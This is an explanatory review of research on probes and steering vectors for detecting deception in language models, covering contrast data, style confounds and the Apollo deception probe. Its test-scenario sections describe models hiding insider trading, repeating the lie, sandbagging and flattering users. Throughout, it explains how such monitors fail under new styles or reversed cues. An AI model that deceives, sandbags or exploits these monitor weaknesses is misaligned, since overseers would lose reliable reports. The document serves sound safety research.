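# Testing probes and steering vectors for safety-relevant concepts outside their training distribution

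## How probes and steering vectors are built from contrast data

A language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes numbers internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and returns a score for a concept such as deception or harmfulness. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the model's internal numbers while it writes, to push its behaviour towards or away from a concept. Safety researchers want to use probes as monitors because a model's written output may not reveal that it is misleading someone. They want to use steering vectors to change behaviour with little computation and no retraining.

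Probes and steering vectors are usually built from contrast data, which consists of paired examples meant to differ only in the target concept. A typical set has a few hundred short, synthetic pairs. Real conversations with a deployed model are longer, messier and mostly about things other than the target concept, and it is an open empirical question whether a probe or steering vector built from the pairs still works on them.

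### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens, using a mechanism called attention, and the result of further computation at the token itself. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. This model is small and old by current standards, but much of the research on steering uses it.

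An activation is the vector at a given layer and token. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running sum that every layer adds to. Instruction-pair probes depend on attention carrying information forward, which lets the activation at one token reflect an instruction that appeared many tokens earlier.

### Building an instruction-pair probe

An instruction-pair probe is trained on the same statements under an honest and a dishonest instruction. The best-known example is the Apollo probe, a deception detector published in 2025 by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. It did well on several staged scenarios. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reproduced the training method on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

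1. Take a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The training set contains about 200 statements, some true and some false.
2. Put the statement into the model's side of a conversation twice. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world". The other follows the same instruction with "a deceptive person" in place of "an honest person". The model composes nothing at this stage; the researchers insert the statement as if the model had produced it.
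3. Drop the last five tokens of the statement. What remains is roughly "The blue whale is the", which stops before the word that would make the sentence true or false.
4. Run the model on both copies and record the activation at one layer for each remaining token. Natarajan and colleagues settled on layer 20, after finding that the choice among three layers explained only 2.7% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes.
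5. Fit a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received. The regression finds a vector of weights w and a constant b such that p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is close to 1 for activations h under the deceptive instruction and close to 0 under the honest one. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.
6. Score a new response by averaging over its tokens. Since w·h is linear, averaging the token scores before the final squashing step gives the same answer as scoring the average activation.

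Both copies contain the same response tokens, so the probe can't tell them apart by their wording, and any difference between the activations must come from the instruction. Removing the final tokens also keeps the probe from learning to detect false sentences.

The training labels record which instruction accompanied each example, not whether the statement is a lie, and some of the "deceptive" examples are the opening words of true statements. The method therefore assumes that a model represents an instruction to deceive in much the same way as it represents deceiving someone for its own reasons. That may well be true in some cases, but building the dataset this way cannot establish it.

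### Difference of means and contrastive activation addition

There is a simpler way to get a direction, with no fitting at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

w = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

The result points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. As a probe, it scores an activation by the dot product w·h. As a steering vector, it goes straight into the model:

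h' = h + λv

where v is the vector, h the original activation, h' the altered one and λ a multiplier that sets the strength. A negative λ pushes the other way.

The standard recipe for v is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. The contrast data are multiple-choice questions with two options. One of Braun's examples concerns myopia, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The question offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The positive example ends with the letter B and the negative example with the letter A, and the rest of the text is the same. Researchers record the activation at the answer letter in both versions, subtract, and average the differences over the whole set:

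v = (1/n) Σ [h(question, positive answer) − h(question, negative answer)]

The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two group means, as Braun points out, because averages distribute over subtraction. The result doesn't depend on how the examples are matched, but pairing puts every question into both groups once, so that dollars, weeks and everything else in the question weigh equally on both sides. The answer letter has to be balanced separately, because a set in which B was always the myopic option would yield a vector for "B rather than A". Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour.

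Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt and measured the probability of the target answer on 50 held-out questions. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept changes to itself, the average probability in Llama 2 13B Chat was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at λ = 1 and 0.45 at λ = −1. For sycophancy, agreeing with users to please them, adding the vector lowered the average from 0.63 to 0.60, a slight change in the wrong direction. Larger multipliers degraded the text. The effect on a single question can differ a good deal from these averages.

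### Why one direction might both read and steer

Using the same vector for probing and steering makes sense if the model represents the concept as a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation can be written as h = r + αf, where f is the concept's unit vector, α is the concept's strength, and r is the rest of the activation. A probe along f measures α, and adding λf changes α to α + λ without changing r.

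*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, treats the linear representation hypothesis as the theoretical basis for this family of methods. The hypothesis is probably only partly true. Braun distinguishes a weak version, that some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, that nearly all are, and judges the strong version almost certainly false for current architectures. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), whether learned embeddings show linear structure depends on the model, the evaluation dataset and the linguistic features studied.

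Even when a concept is linear, the best direction for reading it may differ from the best direction for changing it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes the geometry, which can be illustrated with two-number activations. Suppose the model stores truth t along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature u along (1, 1), so that h = (t + u, u). If u has the same average over true and false statements, the difference of means points along (1, 0). This direction makes a poor probe because its score is t + u, and u is noise. The direction (1, −1) reads t exactly, since (t + u) − u = t. But adding (1, −1) to the activations raises t by 2 and lowers u by 1, because (1, −1) = 2·(1, 0) − 1·(1, 1). Only a push along (1, 0) changes t alone. A classifier fitted for accuracy will tend to find a direction like (1, −1), because cancelling u reduces its errors.

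In real models, probes that classify statements about equally well can differ in how much their directions change the model's output. Marks and Tegmark built probes from statements about which country a city is in, then added each probe's direction to a model's activations for false Spanish–English translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two classified the translations about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

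*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The difference of means and a trained linear probe detected the concepts about equally well, with average AUROC (a ranking score, defined below) of 0.942 and 0.940. As steering vectors, they scored 0.239 and 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

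The most direct test comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They constructed a continuous family of directions, from one that corrects for noise within each group to the plain difference of means:

w(k) ∝ (Σ + kI)⁻¹ (mean(positive) − mean(negative))

Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group, I is the identity matrix, and a larger k means less correction. Steering effects were compared at equal side effects, measured as the change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. Across three models and two concepts, probes performed best with substantial correction (AUROC 0.96–0.98) and dropped to 0.60–0.89 at the difference of means. Steering was strongest nearer the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, it steered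 about as well as the difference of means.

Another reason for the gap is that adding λw to an activation always raises the score of the probe w, but changes the model's output only if later layers respond to the addition. Those layers appear to be sensitive to few directions. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) estimates the effective number at about 23 to 47 in four models with several thousand dimensions each, and the directions vary with the context. Restricting probes to the sensitive directions improved steering by 17–118%, depending on the model, while reducing detection by only 3%. So better probe design can remove some of the conflict between detection and steering.

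A difference of means that detects a concept may still fail to control the model's behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Gemma model with questions about real and invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. The difference of means separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. The paper also found a single direction that both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in formatting marks.

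A direction can also steer a model even when probes trained on the same data classify poorly. Marks and Tegmark computed a difference of means between texts with likely and unlikely final words, without using truth labels. Probes trained on those texts were poor at classifying statements as true or false, yet the direction scored 0.70 in the intervention test on LLaMA-2-13B. This may be because likelihood and truth are strongly correlated in the translation statements. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector detects the intended concept, and a probe that classifies well still needs its own steering test.

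### Terms for test data and scores

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source and style as the training data, as with the 50 held-out multiple-choice questions used by Panickssery and colleagues. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source or style, as when the same researchers removed the answer options and let the model reply freely. The difference from the training data can be small or large. Tan and colleagues count test data as out-of-distribution if the system or user prompt has an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, even though the questions keep their format. Data from an agent working through a long coding task would differ much more.

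On-policy text is text that the model itself generated, such as Gemma's evasive reply to a customer. Off-policy text, such as the blue whale statement, comes from elsewhere, and researchers feed it to the model. Instruction-pair probes train on off-policy text, whereas a monitor in deployment would mostly score on-policy text. A model organism is a model that researchers trained to show a behaviour so that they could study it, such as a chatbot fine-tuned to deny knowing a particular fact.

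Three measures of performance recur. In the examples, deceptive responses are the positives and honest ones the negatives.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | The probability that a random positive scores above a random negative; 0.5 is chance | Deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4; honest ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive response wins 7 of the 9 pairings, so AUROC is 0.78 |
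| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | The share of positives caught when the threshold flags a set share of negatives | With the threshold at a level that flags 1% of honest responses, the probe catches 60 of 100 deceptive ones: recall is 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | The mean of the accuracies on positives and on negatives at a chosen threshold | The probe gets 90% of deceptive and 70% of honest responses right: balanced accuracy is 80% |

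A probe's AUROC and its recall at a low false positive rate can differ sharply. Suppose 5% of honest responses score above every deceptive one and the other 95% score below every deceptive one. AUROC is then 0.95, which looks excellent, but a threshold that flags only 1% of honest responses detects no deceptive ones. Recall at a low false positive rate is what matters for a monitor that runs on millions of mostly honest conversations.

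Balanced accuracy shows when a probe's accuracy is high only because one class is larger. One test set used by Natarajan and colleagues has 94 deceptive and 31 honest responses, so a probe that called everything deceptive would have 75% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. If all the scores rise on new data, the ranking can stay perfect (AUROC 1.0) while every response falls on the same side of the old threshold, which reduces balanced accuracy to 50%.

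An AUROC well under 0.5 on a new dataset means the probe is inverted and tends to rank positives below negatives. The default instruction-pair probe scored 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure.

### What a score on held-out prompts measures

A probe that scores high on held-out prompts in the same style as its training data may still do poorly on other prompts. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the remaining 20%. AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Their default instruction-pair probe, trained on short factual statements, averaged 0.689 across the same ten datasets.

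The near-perfect scores show that the activations contain information separating the honest and deceptive examples in each dataset, that a linear probe can extract it, and that the probe has not merely memorised its training examples. They do not show what that information is. It could be deception or anything else that differs between the two halves of a dataset, and it may not be the same in all ten datasets.

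A classifier can score well using only simple cues. In AxBench, one that only counted words, with no access to activations, reached an average AUROC of 0.914, not far behind the best probes. Many different directions can also pass the same test. Galeone and colleagues found two directions about 83 degrees apart that each separated real from invented entities almost perfectly. Their success on that test is no reason to prefer either one, and they may give different results on another dataset.

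Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities show how a probe meant to detect truth could instead detect probable text. For sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y", LLaMA-2-70B tends to assign higher probability to true statements, with a correlation of 0.85 between truth and probability. A probe for probable text would therefore do well on these sentences, and testing it on held-out city statements of the same form would not reveal the mistake. Adding "not" changes the correlation to −0.63, because "Paris is not in France" is false but "France" is still the most likely ending. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained only on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

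## How prompt style gets into the learned direction

Many features can serve as proxies for truth or deception in contrast data, including probability, the wording of an instruction, the tone of a persona, the format of an answer, and whether the answer does what the prompt asked. Here, "style" loosely means any feature that differs between the positive and negative examples but isn't part of the target concept.

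A difference-of-means vector picks up style to the extent that the positive and negative examples differ in style on average. Its component along any axis of the activations equals the gap between the two groups' averages on that axis. Features with the same average in both groups cancel out, as the wording of the response does in instruction-pair data. The instruction itself doesn't cancel, and neither does anything that comes with it, such as a dishonest character's manner. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance.

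### A worked example with two features

In a toy example, a model's activations contain only two numbers. The first represents the concept and is +1 for deceptive examples and −1 for honest ones. The second represents style and is +3 for theatrical wording and −3 for plain wording. In the training data, every deceptive example is theatrical and every honest one is plain. Each number also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

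The average deceptive activation is (1, 3) and the average honest one is (−1, −3). Their difference, (2, 6), points in the same direction as (1, 3), so the probe scores an activation (a, b) as a + 3b. Logistic regression would find the same direction here, because the noise is equal on both axes.

AUROC depends on the gap between the two classes' average scores relative to the noise. The noise in a + 3b has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) = √10. Subtracting one random score from another multiplies this by √2, giving √20 ≈ 4.47. With normally distributed noise, AUROC = Φ(gap / 4.47), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the pure concept direction (1, 0), the gap is always 2 and the noise in the difference is √2, so its AUROC is Φ(1.41) = 0.92 on every test set.

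| Test data | Average score, deceptive | Average score, honest | Gap | AUROC of (1, 3) | AUROC of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style matches the concept, as in training | 1 + 9 = 10 | −1 − 9 = −10 | 20 | Φ(4.47) ≈ 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Style is constant (0 for all) | 1 | −1 | 2 | Φ(0.45) ≈ 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Style is reversed | 1 − 9 = −8 | −1 + 9 = 8 | −16 | Φ(−3.58) ≈ 0.0002 | 0.92 |

A held-out split of the training data corresponds to the first row, so it can't reveal the problem, and it would mislead a researcher who used it to choose between probes. On that split, a probe for style alone, (0, 1), has a gap of 6 and an AUROC of Φ(6 / 1.41), or about 1.00. The pure concept direction ranks last of the three there, although it is the only one that works on all the test sets.

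More generally, if the concept takes the values ±c and the style ±s, the learned direction is (c, s). Reversing the style makes the gap between the classes along this direction 2(c² − s²), so the probe is inverted whenever the style separates the training classes more widely than the concept does, even if the activations represent the concept well.

The same vector steers poorly. Adding λ(1, 3) changes the concept by λ and the style by 3λ. Moving an activation from honest (−1) to deceptive (+1) takes λ = 2, which also changes the style by 6, enough to turn plain wording fully theatrical. If the prompt was already theatrical, its style ends up at 9, three times the largest value in the training data. Researchers often fix the length of the added vector instead. A vector of length 2 along (1, 3) changes the concept by only 0.63 and the style by 1.90, whereas one along (1, 0) would change the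 concept by 2. Steering along (1, 3) could therefore change the model's writing noticeably but its honesty very little.

### Why fitting a classifier doesn't remove the style

Unlike a difference of means, logistic regression accounts for noise. If the features are independent and normally distributed within each class, with the same variances in both, the ideal weight on each feature is its gap divided by its variance. In the example, if style had a noise standard deviation of 3, it would get a weight of 3/9, and the direction would be (1, 0.33). But synthetic prompts tend to repeat the same template, so their style probably varies very little within a class. If its standard deviation were 0.5, style would get a weight of 3/0.25 = 12, and the direction would be (1, 12), much worse than the difference of means.

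The penalty on large weights adds another bias, which Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) derive formally in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. A feature with a larger scale needs a smaller weight to change the score by the same amount, and smaller weights are penalised less. If a feature's scale doubles, half the weight has the same effect on the score, with a quarter of the penalty. The classifier therefore favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not they relate to the concept.

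Holstege and colleagues propose whitening the activations before fitting the probe, which means decorrelating and rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. Their simulation includes a genuine feature and a spurious one that is five times larger and agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the spurious feature, but whitening brought accuracy close to perfect when there were fewer noise features than training examples. On real data, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 13.5 percentage points in a bird-classification task where the background is a misleading cue, but made no significant difference on a language task.

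Holstege and colleagues give a formula for the weights after whitening when noise features outnumber examples. With the simulation's values, including 90% agreement between the genuine and spurious features, the genuine feature gets a weight of 0.97 and the spurious one 0.02, once the difference in scale is undone. As the agreement approaches 100%, both weights approach 0.50. Whitening therefore needs some examples in which the two features disagree, and instruction-pair data have none, because the instruction always matches the label.

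### Negation, an early case

The problem came up early in work on truth probes. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained by Azaria and Mitchell to recognise true statements failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes might be detecting a feature like "close association" between a city and a country. Like probability, this association goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Negated statements therefore correspond to the reversed-style row of the table, with association as the style. To fix this, Marks and Tegmark trained on statements together with their negations, so that association no longer predicted the label.

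Later work showed that the model matters too. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger and newer model. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The two-feature example suggests a slightly different reading, that both models represent truth but the stronger one represents it more prominently. If c grows past s, a probe trained on the same narrow data is no longer inverted.

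### Eight styles on Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested how style affects deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Probes scored at least 0.998 AUROC on clean data, which were factual questions under system prompts that asked for either honest or intentionally false answers, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper. Across eight new styles (pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic), the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, about chance, for the 27-billion one.

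The styles must have weakened whatever separated honest from deceptive responses, or affected the two classes differently. If a style had only added the same vector to every activation, it would have shifted all the scores equally and left their ranking unchanged.

Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. Average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The larger model's activations had therefore contained a usable signal that the original probe failed to detect. Kumar concludes that narrow training data made the probes fragile and also caused the larger model's apparent weakness.

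Kumar also tested whether the probes were detecting the model's uncertainty rather than deception. If lying is harder than answering honestly, the model's next-token probabilities would be more spread out when it lies (higher entropy). Probe scores correlated with entropy at 0.454 at most, and removing entropy's contribution lowered AUROC by no more than 0.004. This is good evidence that entropy doesn't explain the probes' performance, but they could still be detecting something else that correlates with deception.

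Style-augmented training varied the style, but a system prompt still determined every label, so a probe could still learn to detect the instruction to lie. Papernotes reports that 29–41% of the responses labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the model sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. If those answers were correct, a perfect detector of false answers could not distinguish them from the responses labelled honest, and its AUROC would be only about 0.80–0.86. A probe that scores 0.998 on such labels is probably detecting the instruction. The style experiment is strong evidence that varied training data make a probe robust to style, but much weaker evidence that the probe detects lies.

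### Training data that break the correlation

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for stand-ins of this kind in eight published probes. Three of their test sets reverse the usual relation between truth and another feature. In the one for compliance, the model has to answer a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", ignores the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that reads truth should rank the correct answer as more truthful anyway.

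On Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the eight probes from the literature scored below chance on this test, as did a chat-format variant of one of them. A replica of the Apollo probe scored 0.170. The eighth probe scored 0.956, but it was inverted on several other tests, so this is hardly a success. In the original training data, truthful answers are often also compliant, and apparently that was enough to make compliance a large part of the learned direction.

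Role-play produced a similar failure. Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The Apollo replica separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.862 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. In that setup, a probe could infer the label from the system prompt alone. When both answers followed the character's prompt, AUROC fell to 0.438.

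Their own probe uses much the same kind of training data as the chat-format variant, simple statements and their negations, with one more topic. The more important addition is a set of examples in which the system prompt orders the model to answer a yes/no question wrongly. The training data include both the right and the wrong answer to each question. The wrong answer is the compliant and probable one in these examples, but it is still labeled "false". On the compliance test, AUROC was 0.105 for the variant and 1.000 for their probe.

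That jump is unsurprising because the new examples were designed to separate truth from compliance. The role-play result is more informative because the training data contained no characters with false beliefs. When both answers were given under the same character's prompt, AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976. However, the method still depends on researchers thinking of the right features. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the answer to a follow-up question was nearly perfect on all three reversed test sets but scored 0.171 on the same-prompt role-play test. Something other than likelihood, compliance or the character's stated belief must have caused this failure.

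### Finding a better direction in the same data

Adding new training examples is the most direct remedy, but a researcher may not know which features to vary. Two studies from 2026 instead restrict the probe to directions that seem likely to generalize beyond the training data.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on other datasets, two of which proved difficult. An ordinary probe scored 0.706 on reports by a model that acted as a trader and may have concealed insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

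The researchers first used labels from each test dataset to pick a few of the top 100 components, then fitted the probe's weights on the role-play data alone. With about 15 components, AUROC on responses not used for the selection rose to 0.929 for the trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. These scores are a ceiling, since a real monitor would have no labels from the situation in which it was used. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave little or no improvement over the ordinary probe, because most of them were not the components that helped on the test datasets.

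Yoo and Skapars chose components without test labels by showing a language model the eight training examples highest and the eight lowest on each component. The model described the contrast and rated how likely it was to generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the ceiling. On sandbagging, the harder dataset, it reached 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. Describing components in words therefore helps separate style from substance, but most of the loss on sandbagging remained. The experiment covers one model and one source of training data, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

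In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) took their directions from characters instead. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer ten questions about disclosure as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and as seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. They then used the first three principal components of these vectors as coordinates and gave the probe only each response's position along them. They built a second set of coordinates the same way for sycophancy.

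Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, this method improved AUROC for most pairs in which the training and test data came from different datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred badly. Some scores fell when training and test data came from the same dataset, as one would expect if the coordinates had removed cues that are useful only within that dataset. Averaging over characters and questions should cancel some incidental effects of wording, but it can't remove a manner of speaking that all the deceptive characters share. The researchers also explored several families of characters, and it isn't clear how much the gains depend on which family is used. Still, the method needs no labelled examples from the new dataset, and a similar pattern appeared in a model with 8 billion parameters.

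### Narrow data or no single direction?

These failures have two possible explanations. The model may have a single direction for deception that narrow training data mix with prompt style, which would call for more varied data. Or there may be no single direction because the model represents different kinds of deception differently, in which case varied examples of one kind of lie won't produce a detector for another.

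Suppose one kind of lie changes only the first of two activation numbers, from −1 to +1, and another kind changes only the second, with unit noise as before and no style involved. A probe for the first kind scores 0.92 on that kind and 0.50 on the other. Directions at right angles therefore give chance performance and don't by themselves explain inversion. Inversion would require the two directions to point partly in opposite ways, or something else to reverse between the datasets.

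The failures under new styles and reversed compliance fit the narrow-data explanation well. In both cases, more varied examples repaired a linear probe on the same model, so the activations must have contained a suitable direction. Yoo and Skapars's ceiling also supports this explanation, because the weights that worked on trading reports and sandbagging came from role-play data alone. But only five components were selected for more than one test dataset, so the direction that works may differ from one dataset to the next.

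Kumar rejects the single-direction explanation, partly because a probe using one principal component reached only 0.61–0.80 AUROC, whereas probes using five or more recovered the signal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear probe on five components still combines them into one weighted sum, which is a single direction in the activations. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, which might be topic or length. The result therefore shows that deception isn't the largest source of variation, and few people would have expected it to be.

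In Kumar's transfer tests, probes trained on one kind of deception did poorly on others. According to Papernotes, retraining them at the layer that suited the new dataset didn't help in either of the two largest models, so a badly chosen layer is an unlikely cause. The probes may have failed because the kind of deception changed or because the style did, and these tests can't separate the two because each dataset also has its own style.

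Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a general direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly. Their probes for ordinary kinds of truth, such as definitions and empirical facts, did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. One direction can therefore classify them all, but it may be a sum of several separate directions. In the example with two kinds of lie, the direction (1, 1) scores Φ(1) = 0.84 on both, although the model has no common representation of lying. A stricter test would leave one kind of lie out of the joint training and check whether the probe detects it.

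Ying and colleagues favour a middle position in which general and specific directions coexist. They found that steering along the specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction slightly lowered performance. A direction that works as a general lie detector may therefore be the wrong one to steer with, even after varied training data have removed the prompt style from it.

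## The 2025 test of deception probes on insider trading and sandbagging

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research produced the best-known evidence that simple contrast data can produce a useful deception detector. They trained instruction-pair probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and scored responses in which the model concealed insider trading, underperformed on purpose (sandbagging) or lied while playing a character. They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The training data contained no such scenarios, so the probe seemed to have learned something fairly general about deception.

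### The probe and its test sets

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes Apollo's design and reuses much of it on a smaller model. Apollo applied a strong penalty on large weights and took activations from layer 22 of its model's 80 layers. It also tried other methods, including a difference of means, but logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated conversations.

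The model wrote the test responses itself, in four settings that Yoo and Skapars summarise:

| Test set | Situation | Deceptive response |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The model plays a character who has an opportunity to lie | The character lies |
| Insider trading, report | The model acts as a trader and reports on a trade | It hides its use of inside information |
| Insider trading, confirmation | After hiding this, the model has to confirm that it used no inside information | It repeats the lie |
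| Sandbagging | The prompt tells the model to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others | It underperforms on purpose |

Sandbagging is closer to the training data than it first appears, because the prompt includes an instruction to deceive. In the insider trading scenario, the model decides for itself what to report, so it is the more interesting test.

The contrast data determined the probe's weights but apparently not its layer. When von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they chose layer 22 because it did best on a separate set of role-played lies, whereas layer 4 did best on held-out contrast data. They describe this way of choosing the layer as consistent with Apollo's own procedure. Choosing one layer out of 80 uses far less information than fitting thousands of weights, so the layer choice doesn't account for the result. But repeating the result on a new model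 will probably require some labelled lies as well as the contrast data.

### Setting a threshold on ordinary chat

AUROC requires no threshold, but a monitor has to decide which responses to flag. The staged scenarios are too small for setting a threshold at a 1% false-positive rate. Apollo's released data include 84 honest role-play responses and 80 honest trading responses, so a single false alarm already exceeds 1%. Apollo used Alpaca instead, a public collection of everyday requests and answers. The intended procedure has three steps:

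1. Score every token in each Alpaca answer and average the scores, which gives one number per answer.
2. Set the threshold so that 1% of the answers score above it.
3. Score the deceptive responses in the same way. The share above the threshold is the recall.

The 1% rate applies only to text that resembles Alpaca. If honest answers in a trading scenario tend to score higher than everyday answers, the probe will flag more than 1% of them. Deceptive responses can also score much like ordinary chat, even when the probe separates them from honest responses in the same scenario. In *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal*, a blog post that replicates Apollo's pipeline on the small model Qwen 3.5-4B, the probe separated deceptive from honest role-play with an AUROC of 0.976, but deceptive role-play from Alpaca answers with an AUROC of only 0.642. A threshold based on Alpaca would probably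 miss many of those lies.

### The error in the threshold code

Apollo reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-implemented the method and could reproduce the reported performance only by copying a discrepancy between Apollo's released code and the described method. The code skipped the averaging in step 1 and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores pooled from all the Alpaca answers. It still compared response averages with this threshold in step 3. When Cooney and colleagues calculated the threshold as described, recall on the role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%. They give no corrected figures for insider trading or sandbagging.

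The error raised recall, which is a little surprising. Averages usually vary less than individual tokens, so the top 1% of tokens should start at a higher score than the top 1% of averages. That would make the pooled threshold too strict and reduce recall. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why the opposite happened, but differences in response length could be the cause.

Suppose the calibration set has 980 long answers of 100 tokens each and 20 short answers of 5 tokens each. The long answers average about 0, although 881 of their tokens score above 2. The short answers average around 3, with ten of them above 3, and all 100 of their tokens score above 2. The pooled threshold is 2, because 981 of the 98,100 tokens, or 1%, score above 2. The correct threshold is 3, because ten of the 1,000 answers, or 1%, average above 3. The short answers contain so few tokens that they have almost no effect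 on the pooled threshold, although they have a large effect on the correct one.

With the pooled threshold, the probe flags all 20 short answers, which gives a false-positive rate of 2% instead of 1%. If 96 of 100 deceptive responses average above 2 and 73 average above 3, correcting the threshold reduces recall from 96% to 73%. AUROC stays the same because the correction doesn't change the scores. Anyone who checks only AUROC can therefore miss this kind of error.

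Even the corrected figure is probably not very stable. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo had warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could considerably alter recall.

The difference between 96% and 73% recall also matters less if deception is rare, because most flags will be false either way. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive and a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate is run on a million responses. It will catch 96 or 73 of the 100 deceptive responses and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. Such a monitor could select responses for a second, more expensive check, but its flags alone would be poor evidence of deception.

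### Testing the datasets on smaller models

Bajwa and Poesio trained an instruction-pair probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on Apollo's role-play scenarios. Their best AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.964 for Apollo's probe on the 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest that model size explains the gap, which is plausible, but the test sets also differed. Theirs paired an honest and a deceptive answer for every scenario, whereas Apollo scored the responses its model generated.

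Probes on the same 8-billion-parameter model did much better on a set called AI Liar, where the best one reached 0.992. In this set, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical, so the label depends only on the system prompt. In the role-play set, the prompt is the same and the label depends on what the answer says.

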